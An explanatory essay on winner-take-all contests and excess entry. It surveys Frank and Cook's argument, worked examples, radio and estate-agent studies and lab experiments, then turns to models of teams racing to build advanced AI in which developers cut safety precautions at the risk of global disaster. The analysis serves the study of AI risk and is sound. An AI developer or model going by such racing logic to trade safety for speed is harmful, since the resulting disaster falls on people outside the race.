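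Some of Frank and Cook's evidence fits more than one explanation. They report that the number of American dentists earning more than $120,000 a year, in 1989 dollars, rose by 78 percent between 1979 and 1989, although average earnings rose only slightly and the number of dentists fell a little. But a dentist can treat only one patient at a time. Frank and Cook cite a dental journal editor who suggested that demand for cosmetic work had grown, and Perri observes that this could widen the gap in pay even in an ordinary competitive market.

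Frank argued in a newspaper column, excerpted in NYU Stern's faculty news, that the internet had not reversed the trend, even though it made obscure books and songs easier to find. He cited figures from Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School: songs that sold more than a million digital copies made up 7 percent of sales in 2007 and 15 percent in 2011. This suggests that the prize for a hit was growing, but it doesn't establish that too many people were trying to become musicians.

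### Too many contestants

The book's sixth chapter is called "Too Many Contestants?". SoBrief, a website of automated book summaries, describes an example in which people can either make pots for a reliable wage or compete for one lucrative singing contract. Each new singer lowers every other singer's chance of winning, but she may consider only her own chance. Someone would have won the contract without her, so she adds value only if she turns out to be better than that person. Either way, society loses the pots she would have made.

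A numerical version, with invented figures, shows how far this can go. Suppose that each person's talent is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 120, and that nobody knows her own talent until she has competed. The best contestant earns an amount equal to her talent, the others earn nothing, and anyone can earn 9 by making pots. With *n* contestants, the best has an expected talent of 120*n*/(*n* + 1), so the expected gain to society is

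120*n* / (*n* + 1) − 9*n*

All contestants have the same chance of winning, so each can expect to earn 120/(*n* + 1).

| Number of contestants | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected talent of the best | 60 | 90 | 96 | 110.8 | 111.4 |
| Value of the pots not made | 9 | 27 | 36 | 108 | 117 |
| Net gain to society | 51 | 63 | 60 | 2.8 | −5.6 |
| Expected earnings of each contestant | 60 | 30 | 24 | 9.2 | 8.6 |

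Three contestants would be best. A fourth raises the expected talent of the winner by 6, which is less than the 9 she would have earned from making pots. She competes anyway because she can expect to earn 24 from singing, of which 18 comes out of the other three singers' expected earnings. People keep joining until there are twelve contestants, because a thirteenth would expect to earn more from pottery. Going from three contestants to twelve gives up 81 in pottery earnings and raises the winner's expected talent by about 21, so almost the whole gain from holding the contest disappears.

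This is business stealing again, except that entrants take chances of winning from each other instead of sales. *When winners take all* (Darden School of Business, 2014) quotes Frank and Cook's comparison with the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared pasture because each considers the benefit to his own cattle but not the grass lost to everyone else's.

An extra contestant's earnings can overstate the loss to society, which is what the contestant would have produced elsewhere minus what they add to the contest. The Big Questions' blog post *Arsenic and gold medals* (2010) concerns a race in which an additional athlete collects $2 million but adds only $0.1 million to the value of the event. A reader asked whether society had lost the $1.9 million difference or, if the athlete could have produced $0.5 million elsewhere, only $0.4 million. The loss is $0.4 million, because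 the $1.9 million is a transfer from the other athletes. Overcrowding therefore does the most harm when it draws in talented people with other valuable uses for their time.

### When people overrate their chances

Frank and Cook believe that real contestants, unlike the twelve singers in the example, often misjudge their chances. According to SoBrief, they cite a survey in which most starting players in the top division of American college basketball expected to start in the NBA one day, although fewer than 5 percent do. People remember the few famous successes more easily than the many failures.

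If each singer thought her chance of winning was twice what it really is, twenty-five would compete. The best of them would have an expected talent of about 115, but the pots they didn't make would be worth 225, so society would be about 110 worse off than with no contest. This loss is possible because overconfident singers join even when they will do worse on average than in their other job. When people judge their chances correctly and care only about average earnings, nobody joins if she expects to do worse than in her other job, so overcrowding can use up the entire gain from a contest but can't turn it into a loss.

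The basketball survey shows that the players were too hopeful, but it is weaker evidence of excess entry, because many might have played college basketball anyway for enjoyment or a scholarship. Testing whether overconfidence draws people into contests requires an experiment that compares their entry decisions with their beliefs. Economists began running such experiments soon after the book appeared.

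### Too much spending by each contestant

A contest can waste resources even when it has the right number of contestants. The book's seventh chapter, "The Problem of Wasteful Investment", concerns what each contestant spends to finish ahead. An athlete gains an advantage if he alone takes steroids, but if all the athletes take them, their ranking may be much the same as before and they have all damaged their health. The encyclopedia entry calls such spending "mutually offsetting".

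Suppose that a job pays 90, its full value to society, and that anyone could do it equally well. Each applicant's chance of getting it equals her share of the applicants' total spending on coaching. As before, each could earn 9 elsewhere. With three applicants, each does best to spend 20, and each has the same one-in-three chance she would have if nobody bought coaching. A fourth person stays away because she could expect only about 6 after paying for coaching. The job produces 90, but the three applicants use up 60 in coaching and 27 in lost work elsewhere, leaving society with a gain of 3.

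In this example, banning the coaching reduces the gain to society from 3 to zero, because overcrowding replaces the wasteful spending. Competitors now give up only their wage, so ten people apply, and together they give up work worth 90. If a rule limited the number of applicants to three, as the number of lanes limits a swimming final, the ban would save the full 60. Wasteful spending and overcrowding therefore need separate attention, because a remedy for one can make the other worse.

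Some spending also improves what the contestants produce. Training that makes every athlete faster may give spectators a better race even if the order of finish stays the same, so only the spending that adds nothing of value is waste.

The steroid example is also a race to the bottom, but one without a hazard externality, since each athlete mainly harms himself.

### Objections to the overcrowding argument

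The singing example already includes one possible benefit of crowded contests, that a larger field finds a better winner. But its result depends on the winner earning everything her talent is worth. If her songs were worth twelve times what she earned, twelve contestants would be the best number, and if they were worth even more, too few people might compete. The same condition applies to patent races, where entry is most wasteful if the winner captures most of the value.

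A larger field may also do less to find talent than the example suggests. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (2020) points out that luck matters a great deal when only a few people receive the rewards. If luck alone chose the singer, her talent would average 60 however many people competed, and every contestant after the first would be a waste. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Less competition, more meritocracy*, add that contestants respond to stronger competition by taking more risks, gambling on an unusually good performance. When many contestants gamble, the winner is more likely to be someone whose gamble succeeded and less likely to be the most talented, so a smaller contest can sometimes select better people.

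A more serious difficulty for Frank and Cook is that people sort themselves by ability. Suppose that twelve people are considering the singing contest and that each knows her own talent but not the others'. Someone with talent *t* is the best of the twelve with probability (*t*/120)^11, so competing is worthwhile only if

*t* × (*t*/120)^11 > 9

This holds for talents above about 97. On average only 2.3 people compete, and society's expected gain is 83 instead of 2.8. Overcrowding disappears because the least talented contestant wins only if nobody else competes, so she takes nothing from anyone.

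The overcrowding argument is therefore weaker the better people know their own ability before they give up another career. It is probably weak for sprinters, who can compare their times with the world's best while still at school. It is stronger in fields where people need years of work to find out how good they are, and stronger still if they overrate themselves, since an overconfident person with a talent of 80 may think she is above the cutoff.

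Losers may also learn something useful. If competing gives each singer skills worth 4 in her next job, the net cost of trying falls from 9 to 5. But she takes this into account when deciding whether to compete, so twenty-three people enter where four would be best, and they again use up the whole gain. Skills reduce the waste only if other people receive the benefit, for instance if former singers teach their neighbours for free. If each contestant created a benefit of 4 for others, twelve would still compete where four would be best, but the loss would be about 25 instead of 60.

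Caution might also keep people out. With twelve contestants, each gives up a certain 9 for a one-in-twelve chance of winning about 111, a trade many people would refuse. But caution alone would reduce the number to three only if people insisted on expected earnings of more than 24 before giving up a certain 9. Some people probably are that cautious, especially if they couldn't pay the rent after losing. But the people who enter a risky profession are likely to be the least cautious, or to have families who can support them if they fail.

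Too few people may get a chance when somebody else pays for the trial. A record company that spends money on an unknown singer can lose her to a rival as soon as she proves to be a star, so it has a reason to keep hiring familiar, mediocre performers instead. Terviö, one of the economists behind the assignment models in Autor's slides, studied this problem in work on talent discovery. The problem is the reverse of Frank and Cook's case, in which contestants pay for their own trials.

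### Remedies

Frank and Cook propose reducing the prize or limiting what contestants may do to win it. The encyclopedia entry calls such measures "positional arms control", and its examples include steroid bans, limits on the tax relief companies receive for executives' pay, and progressive income taxes. In their 2013 article, they describe the rivalry for top positions as costly and unproductive and defend agreements to reduce the largest prizes.

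In the singing example, a tax of two-thirds on the winner's earnings would reduce the number of contestants to three. Each could expect to keep 10, slightly more than she would earn making pots, but a fourth contestant would reduce that to 8. Society would gain 63, of which the government would collect 60. The tax has to be progressive for this to work. If potters also paid two-thirds, competing would be as attractive relative to making pots as it was without the tax, and twelve people would enter.

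This case for progressive taxation doesn't depend on a dislike of inequality, although *Losing Argument*, Reason's critical review of the book, begins with rising inequality. According to *What is wrong with winner takes all*, a philosophical paper, theorists unanimously condemn winner-takes-all outcomes but seldom explain successfully what makes them wrong. Frank and Cook give one reason, which is that the prize diverts people from work in which they would have produced more.

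This reason for the tax holds only where there are too many contestants, which a tax collector can't easily observe. If the winning song were worth twelve times what the singer earned, or if potential singers already knew how good they were, the same tax would keep out people whose attempts were worth making.

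## Tests of excess entry in markets and experiments, 1999–2025

It is hard to tell whether a market has too many entrants, because nobody observes how many would have been best. About 62 percent of new American manufacturing plants left the market within five years and 80 percent within ten, according to older figures quoted in *Explaining excess entry in winner-take-all markets* (Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni, 2022). High failure rates like these don't prove that too many firms entered, because a venture with a small chance of a very large success can be worth starting even if most such ventures fail.

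Economists have therefore used two other methods. Some estimate the costs and revenues of a real industry and calculate how many firms would have produced the largest surplus. Others write the rules of an entry game, so that they know the best number of entrants, and pay volunteers to play it. Nearly all of this work concerns waste. The main exception is a study of biologists racing to publish, which bears on whether having rivals makes people less careful.

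### Radio stations

A radio station's costs hardly depend on how many people listen, which makes the industry convenient for measuring the waste from duplicated fixed costs. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel estimated how listening and advertising revenue varied with the number of stations in each market. They had no data on the stations' costs, so they inferred them by assuming free entry. If a city has ten stations, each must be covering its cost, and an eleventh would presumably lose money. The cost of a station therefore lies between what each of ten stations earns and what each of eleven would earn.

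Berry and Waldfogel then calculated how many stations would have been best for stations and advertisers together. Free entry produced about four times that number. They estimated the resulting loss at 40 percent of industry revenue in their 1996 working paper and at 45 percent in the 1999 article.

These figures leave out the listeners, who pay nothing. Advertisers paid 4.5 cents for each hour one person listened. Berry and Waldfogel found that the actual number of stations would have been optimal if extra programming was worth about three times as much to listeners, or roughly 14 cents an hour. That isn't much for an hour of entertainment, so whether radio had too many stations depends heavily on a benefit with no market price.

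The original model also left out differences between formats, such as rock and country. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2015) included them in *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, using data from 2001. Applied to the new data, the old model again implied that there were four times as many stations as optimal. The new model implied that there were about twice as many, and that closing 50 to 60 percent of the stations in most formats would have been best for stations and advertisers. Berry and colleagues found it difficult to identify which feature of the model caused the change, but its direction fits the theory, since an entrant that offers something different takes less business from its rivals. They also converted listeners' benefits into money under several assumptions and argued that there were probably still too many stations.

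Stations also appeared to spend too much on quality. In at least 80 percent of the markets that had a high-quality station, converting one to low quality would have produced a clear gain, while the reverse change was never clearly worthwhile. Berry and colleagues inferred quality from each station's share of the audience because they could not observe it directly. Their result resembles the wasteful investment that Frank and Cook describe, because a station that pays for better programmes may win many of its new listeners from competing stations.

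All these estimates assume free entry, but American stations need a federal licence. Where licences were scarce, stations may have earned much more than their costs. The costs inferred from their revenue would then be too high, and so would the estimated waste.

Congress relaxed the limits on local radio ownership in 1996, and average concentration in major markets rose by almost 65 percent between 1993 and 1997. In *Mergers, Station Entry, and Programming Variety in Radio Broadcasting*, Berry and Waldfogel studied 243 markets in both years and found that concentration reduced entry but increased the variety of programmes. One explanation is that owners placed their stations in similar formats to leave no gap for a rival. The number of firms can therefore be a poor measure of how much choice buyers have.

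### Estate agents

American real estate agents have typically charged 6 percent of the sale price, however expensive the house. Their market therefore resembles Mankiw and Whinston's cartel, in which entrants do not compete on price and divide the revenue.

Suppose an estate agent needs to earn $48,000 a year to stay in the business. In a city where houses cost $200,000, each sale brings in $12,000, so she must sell four a year. In a second city, where houses cost $400,000, two sales are enough. With free entry, the second city will have twice as many agents for the same number of sales. None of them will earn more, and selling an expensive house may take no more work than selling a cheap one.

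Hsieh and Moretti (2003), in *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?*, compared American cities and found that where housing was more expensive, more people worked as real estate agents and each sold fewer houses per hour of work. A typical agent's real wage was no higher in these cities, so the extra commission had paid for more agents' time.

Hsieh and Moretti could not completely rule out that the additional agents provided better service. But buyers in expensive cities spent only slightly longer searching for a house, and homes there sold faster, so there is little sign that each sale needed much more work.

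Barwick and Pathak (2015), in *The Costs of Free Entry*, studied real estate agents in Greater Boston between 1998 and 2007 and found that entry lowered the average quality of service. They attributed 24 percent of entry to the rise in house prices in the first half of the 2000s. In their simulation, halving the commission rate would reduce the number of agents by 40 percent, lead each remaining agent to sell 73 percent more houses, and save resources worth 23 percent of the industry's revenue. No such cut took place, so these figures depend on a model of how agents decide to enter and leave. Still, the two studies together make a good case that a large reward attracted people whose work added little.

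### Entry games with and without skill

In a standard market entry game, players choose, without talking to one another, between a fixed payment and a market that pays each entrant less as more people enter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran such games in the 1980s and found that the number of entrants was very close to the Nash equilibrium, which he said "looks like magic". Experiments by James Sundali, Amnon Rapoport and others in the 1990s had similar results. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012), in *Endogenous entry in contests*, describe only slight deviations from equilibrium in this literature, with slightly too many entrants when the equilibrium number is small and slightly too few when it is large.

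These results don't show that free entry is efficient, because the equilibrium itself can have too many entrants. Experimenters often reserve the term "excess entry" for entry above the equilibrium, where entrants should expect to earn less than they would by staying out.

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo observed excess entry in an experiment that paid entrants according to their rank in each round. The number of entrants matched the equilibrium when ranks were random, but too many people entered when ranks depended on a trivia quiz. Excess entry was greater among volunteers who had known when they signed up that skill would matter. They apparently forgot that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good at quizzes.

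Laferrière and colleagues report that in later experiments, overconfidence led too many people to enter contests when the task was easy but not when it was difficult. This is likely because people focus on how well they will do and pay too little attention to their rivals, who will also find the task easy or difficult.

### When one entrant takes everything

Fischbacher and Thöni (2007), in *Excess entry in an experimental winner-take-all market*, removed skill from the game. They divided 129 students in Zurich into groups of 7 or 11 and reshuffled the groups after each of ten rounds. A student could stay out and receive 45 points on average, or enter a market in which one entrant, chosen at random, took the whole prize. Each point slightly raised the student's chance of winning 50 Swiss francs at the end.

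The prize grew with the number of entrants, to reflect Frank and Cook's argument that a larger field produces a better winner. But it grew too slowly to justify a second entrant.

| Number of entrants | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's prize (points) | 100 | 130 | 155 | 175 | 190 | 200 |
| Average earnings of each entrant | 100 | 65 | 51.7 | 43.8 | 38 | 33.3 |
| Group's gain compared with nobody entering | 55 | 40 | 20 | −5 | −35 | −70 |

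One entrant would have been best for the group. In equilibrium, an average of between 3 and 3.8 would enter, whatever the size of the group, and this would already have wasted most or all of the gain from the market. An average of 4.11 actually entered in groups of 7 and 5.32 in groups of 11, and the additional entrants turned the gain into a loss.

Fischbacher and Thöni asked students to guess how many others would enter, and the guesses were close to correct on average. Underestimating the competition therefore does not explain why the students entered. In the larger groups, 256 of the 319 decisions to enter came from students who expected more than three rivals. An entrant with four rivals earns only 38 points on average.

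The evidence that larger groups worsen excess entry is thinner. Fischbacher and Thöni ran only three sessions with each group size. The average number of entrants was 3.97, 4.13 and 4.23 in the small-group sessions, and 4.25, 5.10 and 6.60 in the large-group sessions. The lowest large-group average is barely above the highest small-group average.

Mistakes could also explain why entry rose with group size. Someone who chooses at random enters half the time, so mistakes pull the number of entrants toward half the group, which is 5.5 people in a group of 11 and 3.5 in a group of 7. Mistakes alone cannot explain why more than four people entered in the groups of 7.

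To test whether having a single winner causes excess entry, Laferrière and colleagues compared two markets with the same average payoff. Entrants split the market equally in one, while a randomly chosen entrant took all of it in the other. In St. Gallen, 154 students played both games for 20 rounds each, in groups of 14, with nearly the same payoffs as in Fischbacher and Thöni. People who cared only about average earnings would treat the two markets alike, and risk-averse people would prefer the one with equal shares.

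The students did the opposite, with an average of 6.08 entering the winner-take-all market and 4.39 entering the equal-shares market, compared with 3.52 in the equilibrium where all players behave alike. By the last two rounds, entry into the equal-shares market no longer differed significantly from the equilibrium, but entry into the winner-take-all market was still well above it.

### Why long odds attract people

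Laferrière and colleagues checked several explanations for the extra entry. The students' guesses about the number of rivals were again accurate on average. Some students were willing to pay to keep a lottery symbol they had picked themselves, as though their choice could affect the draw, but these students entered no more often than the rest. The pleasure of beating other people did not seem to matter either. Another 53 students faced the same gamble alone, with payoffs based on the recorded choices of earlier groups, and took it about as often as the original players.

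The explanation they favour is **probability weighting**, the tendency to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. It is part of Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. In the version that Laferrière and colleagues used, a person who has a chance *p* of winning a single prize gives it the weight

*w*(*p*) = *δp*^*γ* / (*δp*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)

If *γ* and *δ* both equal one, people weight each chance by its actual probability. A *γ* below one means they give small chances more weight and large chances less, and a *δ* below one means they are more pessimistic in general. Laferrière and colleagues estimated both numbers by having 134 students in Lausanne, who had already played both market games, choose between lotteries and sure sums of money. The estimates were 0.517 for *γ* and 0.929 for *δ*, which give the following weights.

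| True chance of winning | 50% | 33% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the decision | 48% | 39% | 31% | 23% | 11% |

With these estimates, the model predicts 7.28 entrants in the winner-take-all market and 3.92 under equal shares. In the winner-take-all market, each entrant has about a 14 percent chance of winning but acts as though it were 26 percent. Under equal shares, an entrant overestimates the small chance of being alone in the market but equally overestimates the small chance of sharing it with many others, so the two errors largely offset each other.

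Probability weighting explains average entry better than it explains individual students' decisions. Laferrière and colleagues classified 117 of the 134 students as people who weight probabilities and the other 17 as people who don't. The first group entered the winner-take-all market 14 percentage points more often, though 17 people is a small comparison group. The second group also entered more often than the equilibrium predicts. The strength of each student's bias, estimated separately, did not significantly predict how often that student entered.

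Experience may also weaken the effect. In the Lausanne sessions, groups that had already played 20 rounds of the other game averaged 4.94 entrants in the winner-take-all market and 4.18 under equal shares, a gap of less than one entrant.

Laferrière and colleagues suggest testing ways to make the true odds clearer, which could reduce entry if people enter because they misjudge probabilities, but their own results are discouraging. In one version of the solitary game, they gave students a table showing how often each number of entrants had occurred, and the students still took the gamble 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 40.5 percent in the original game.

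### Contests in which entrants also spend

Entrants in these games make no further decisions, whereas real competitors also decide how much to spend on winning. Morgan and colleagues added this spending decision in an experiment where 102 students at the University of Nottingham played 50 rounds in groups of six. Anyone who stayed out received 10 points. Entrants could buy tickets in a raffle for a prize of 50 points in some groups and 200 in others.

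Theory predicted two entrants for the small prize and four for the large one, and the averages in the second half of the experiment were 2.5 and 3.7. Morgan and colleagues report that, once the players had adjusted to the game, contestants for the small prize earned about 5 percent less than people who stayed out, and contestants for the large prize earned about 10 percent more, including the 100 points that everyone received in each round.

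Even the equilibrium number of entrants is very wasteful in this contest, because the prize doesn't grow as more people enter. If four people compete for the 200 points, theory predicts that each will spend 37.5 points on tickets and give up the 10 points for staying out, for a total of 190 points. A single entrant would win the same prize and give up only 10 points.

Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, found a similar pattern among 216 students at Florida State University. They kept the prize at 120 points and varied the payment for staying out. When this payment was low, theory predicted an average of 4.6 entrants per group of six, but about three entered. When it was high, the prediction was 1.4 and about 2.2 entered. The observed averages come from the last 15 of the 40 rounds analysed, after the students had had time to learn.

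In every version of this experiment, entrants spent more than theory predicted, averaging between 29 and 46 points each instead of about 20. When staying out paid well and few people entered, entrants spent an average of 46 points if they knew how many rivals they had and 29 if they didn't. Boosey and colleagues attribute the high spending to a taste for winning and to the regret people would feel if they gave up a good alternative and then lost.

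Entrants do not always overspend. In the late rounds of Morgan and colleagues' large-prize contests, groups with five entrants spent 29 percent less than predicted. Together, the two experiments suggest that a bigger prize does not always push entry above equilibrium, and that a contest with only a few entrants can still waste a lot.

### Haste and quality in structural biology

Players in these games can overspend, but they cannot gain time by doing worse work. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied the temptation to rush among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The team that publishes a discovery first gets a disproportionate share of the credit. Once a team has collected its data, it can publish quickly or spend more time improving its model of the protein and risk losing the race.

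In Hill and Stein's theoretical model, the most promising proteins attract the most teams. This competition makes each team more likely to lose the race if it delays, so it spends less time improving its work. The most important structures can therefore have the lowest quality.

Hill and Stein tested this prediction with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit the protein structures they have solved. It records when teams collected their data and deposited their results, along with objective measures of quality, such as how closely a structure fits the experimental data. To estimate how promising each protein had looked in advance, they predicted its citations from what scientists already knew about it. More promising proteins attracted more competing teams, who finished faster and produced lower-quality structures.

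Another possible explanation is that promising proteins are harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics consortia, groups funded to solve the structures of many proteins, whose scientists had less to gain from publishing first. Quality fell less with promise in the consortia than elsewhere. Difficulty alone should have lowered it equally in both, so the result suggests that the race to publish was partly responsible. The comparison is imperfect because proteins weren't randomly assigned to the two kinds of team.

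This is evidence that competition can reduce care, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an additional rival. A promising protein offers a larger reward and also attracts more teams, and either the reward or the competition could make scientists hurry. If the reward is the main cause, removing one team would do little to slow the others.

In separate work, Hill and Stein found that such races between scientists are not winner-take-all. Most losing teams still published, though their papers received fewer citations. Competitors can therefore start hurrying even when losing would still leave them with part of the reward.

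### From small entrants to a few large firms

The radio studies concern the kind of market most like frontier AI, where firms have large fixed costs and sell partly similar products. They suggest that waste from excess entry depends on how similar the products are and how much users gain without paying for it. Their method would be harder to apply to AI developers because it infers a station's costs from its current revenue, and an AI firm may accept years of losses in the hope of a much larger reward later.

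People need little money to become estate agents, and thousands can enter the market when commissions rise. Few organisations can pay for a frontier training run, so entry on that scale is unlikely among AI firms. It is more plausible among people choosing careers, who can individually move into a well-paid field.

The laboratory findings come from students playing for small sums, which averaged 37 Swiss francs per participant in St. Gallen. Laferrière and colleagues cite evidence that business executives also overweight small chances, so the bias may not be limited to students. But the bias matters mainly for people with long odds. By their estimates, a firm with a one-in-three chance of winning would treat it as 39 percent, while a firm with a 2 percent chance would treat it as 11 percent. Probability weighting could therefore help explain why outsiders and their investors join a race,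 but it explains much less about the firms already near the front.

It is less clear whether the overconfidence seen in experiments also applies to frontier AI. Training a leading model is very difficult, and difficult tasks did not attract too many entrants in experiments. But founders choose to enter because they believe in their own ability, as did the volunteers for Camerer and Lovallo's quiz, who overlooked that their competitors had volunteered for the same reason.

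Hill and Stein's finding about haste is easier to apply to a small number of serious competitors, since it concerns professionals whose careers depend on their results. The effect may differ in size among AI developers. Other scientists can examine a poor protein structure and replace it with a better one, so haste usually does limited and reversible harm. An AI developer has more to lose from a serious accident, so it has a stronger reason to be careful, but much of the harm could fall on people outside the firm.

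## The first models of teams racing to build AI, 2013–2023

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the winner's haste can cause a disaster for everyone, whereas the biologists in Hill and Stein's study did limited harm by hurrying. The report, from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, became the starting point for many later models of AI races. It is about danger rather than waste. Its teams pay nothing to enter, so it cannot show whether too many have entered.

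### The rules of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first advanced AI, which will be very powerful. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Precautions therefore always slow a team down, and the losers' precautions have no effect on the risk.

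A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works. At an enmity of 1, called full enmity in the table below, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds at most one point to its score. If µ is 10, one point rarely makes up for a difference in skill, but if µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being reckless. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk of disaster falls when skill matters more and when enmity is lower.

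### What each team chooses

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. The extra risk matters only if the team would have won anyway, so it costs ε/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

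*s* = µ / (*en*)

If this is more than 1, teams take full precautions. Adding a team makes every team less careful because each is less likely to win, and a team's recklessness can cause a disaster only if it wins.

A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, can adjust its precautions to its strength. Weaker teams cut their safety further, though the most capable team still wins. The balance of gain and cost now reduces to *e*(*n* − 1)*s* = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is

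*s* = *x* / (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety of 0.4 if it has one rival and 0.16 if it has four.

When all capabilities are public, only the two strongest teams matter. Let Δ be the gap between their capabilities. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of less than *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up. It therefore has no reason to overtake if

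*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, Δ/*e*, or full safety if the gap is larger than *e*. Suppose the two strongest teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 1. The leader's safety is then 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The runner-up takes no precautions, and the leader would lose if it were any more careful.

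The gap between the two strongest teams shrinks on average as the number of teams grows. If capabilities are random points between 0 and 1, *n* teams divide that range into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length, and one of those pieces is the gap. The average gap is therefore one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, so the expected risk is 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula, 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when µ is no greater than *e*, gives the same figures.

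### Adding more teams

Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ is 1.

| | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 8 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, no information | 50% | 67% | 80% | 88% |
| Full enmity, own or all capabilities known | 67% | 75% | 83% | 89% |
| Enmity of 0.5, no information | 0% | 33% | 60% | 75% |
| Enmity of 0.5, own capability known | 56% | 63% | 72% | 80% |
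| Enmity of 0.5, all capabilities known | 42% | 53% | 67% | 78% |

Risk rises along every row, but each additional team usually adds less than the one before. In the second row, the third team adds 8 percentage points, while the sixth, seventh and eighth together add less than 6. The second team adds the most risk. In this model, a team with no rivals would choose full safety, so adding a second team raises the risk from zero to 67 percent.

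The model assumes that a winner with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts. If such a winner caused a disaster only a tenth of the time, the same reasoning with public capabilities and an enmity of 1 would give a risk of 6.7 percent for two teams and 8.3 percent for five. Going from two teams to five would still raise the risk by a quarter.

Extra teams don't always increase the risk. Armstrong and colleagues say that the risk strictly rises with the number of teams when no team has any information, but by their own formula it stays at zero until enmity times the number of teams (*en*) exceeds µ. If µ is 2 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is zero with two, three or four teams and 20 percent with five.

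When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk. If skill matters a lot, only weak teams cut corners, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8, where the risk is only 5 percent. At an enmity of 1, the threshold is about 7.3, where the risk is 2.5 percent. The threshold is much lower for friendlier teams. At an enmity of 0.1, it is about 1.24, where the risk is still 26 percent.

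Armstrong and colleagues concluded that merging teams would usually help and that dividing them would help only in very specific situations. Later work examined or replaced several assumptions on which that conclusion depends.

### Which teams matter

The number of teams is fixed in advance, and their capabilities are random. When capabilities are public, a newcomer changes the risk only if it becomes one of the two strongest teams, because otherwise the gap between the top two stays the same. A sixth team has a one-in-three chance of reaching the top two if its capability is drawn from the same range as the others'.

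Real newcomers do not start at random positions, since a firm that hires experienced researchers may start close to the front. If taking part were expensive, the teams furthest behind would probably be the first to stay out, and their absence would not affect a race between two well-informed leaders. Reducing the number of contenders could therefore do little for safety if it removed only those teams.

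### Whether safety has to cost speed

The 2013 model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, all of which can reward precautions. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from being early. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability and market pressure had made unsafe products costly for the companies themselves.

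They expected these incentives to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge whether a complex model is safe, and many victims of an accident might not be customers. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking a catastrophe.

In their account, a company certain to be first would be only as careful as these incentives made worthwhile. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a lone team is perfectly safe. Removing rivals would therefore not remove the danger, and strong liability rules might make even a crowded industry reasonably careful.

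Askell and colleagues argue that companies can avoid a race to the bottom more easily when they trust one another, when they have much to gain from cooperating and much to lose if everyone cuts corners, and when a company that cuts corners alone gains little and does the others little harm. They don't list the number of companies as a factor, though trust is presumably harder to build among many than among a few. They also don't measure how strong any of these incentives are.

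### Whether the first team wins everything

Being first may also be worth less than the 2013 model assumes. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its experience in the market, and that AI development may have no finish line. In that case, companies would still hurry to stay ahead, especially when the gap between them was small. Sharing the prize would also weaken the incentive to race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) showed that sharing has the same effect on safety as lower enmity.

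Luck can also decide who wins. In the 2013 model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied two states whose scores, *k*₁ and *k*₂, affect only their chances. The first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 percent when it is 6 and over 99 percent when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the results with public capabilities approach those of the 2013 model. When *m* is close to zero, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so both states take full precautions.

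Decisiveness also affects one of the 2013 model's most surprising results, that information can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when they didn't know any team's capability, including their own. At an enmity of 1, knowing every team's capability was at least as dangerous as knowing only their own. At lower enmity, it could be safer, as the table shows.

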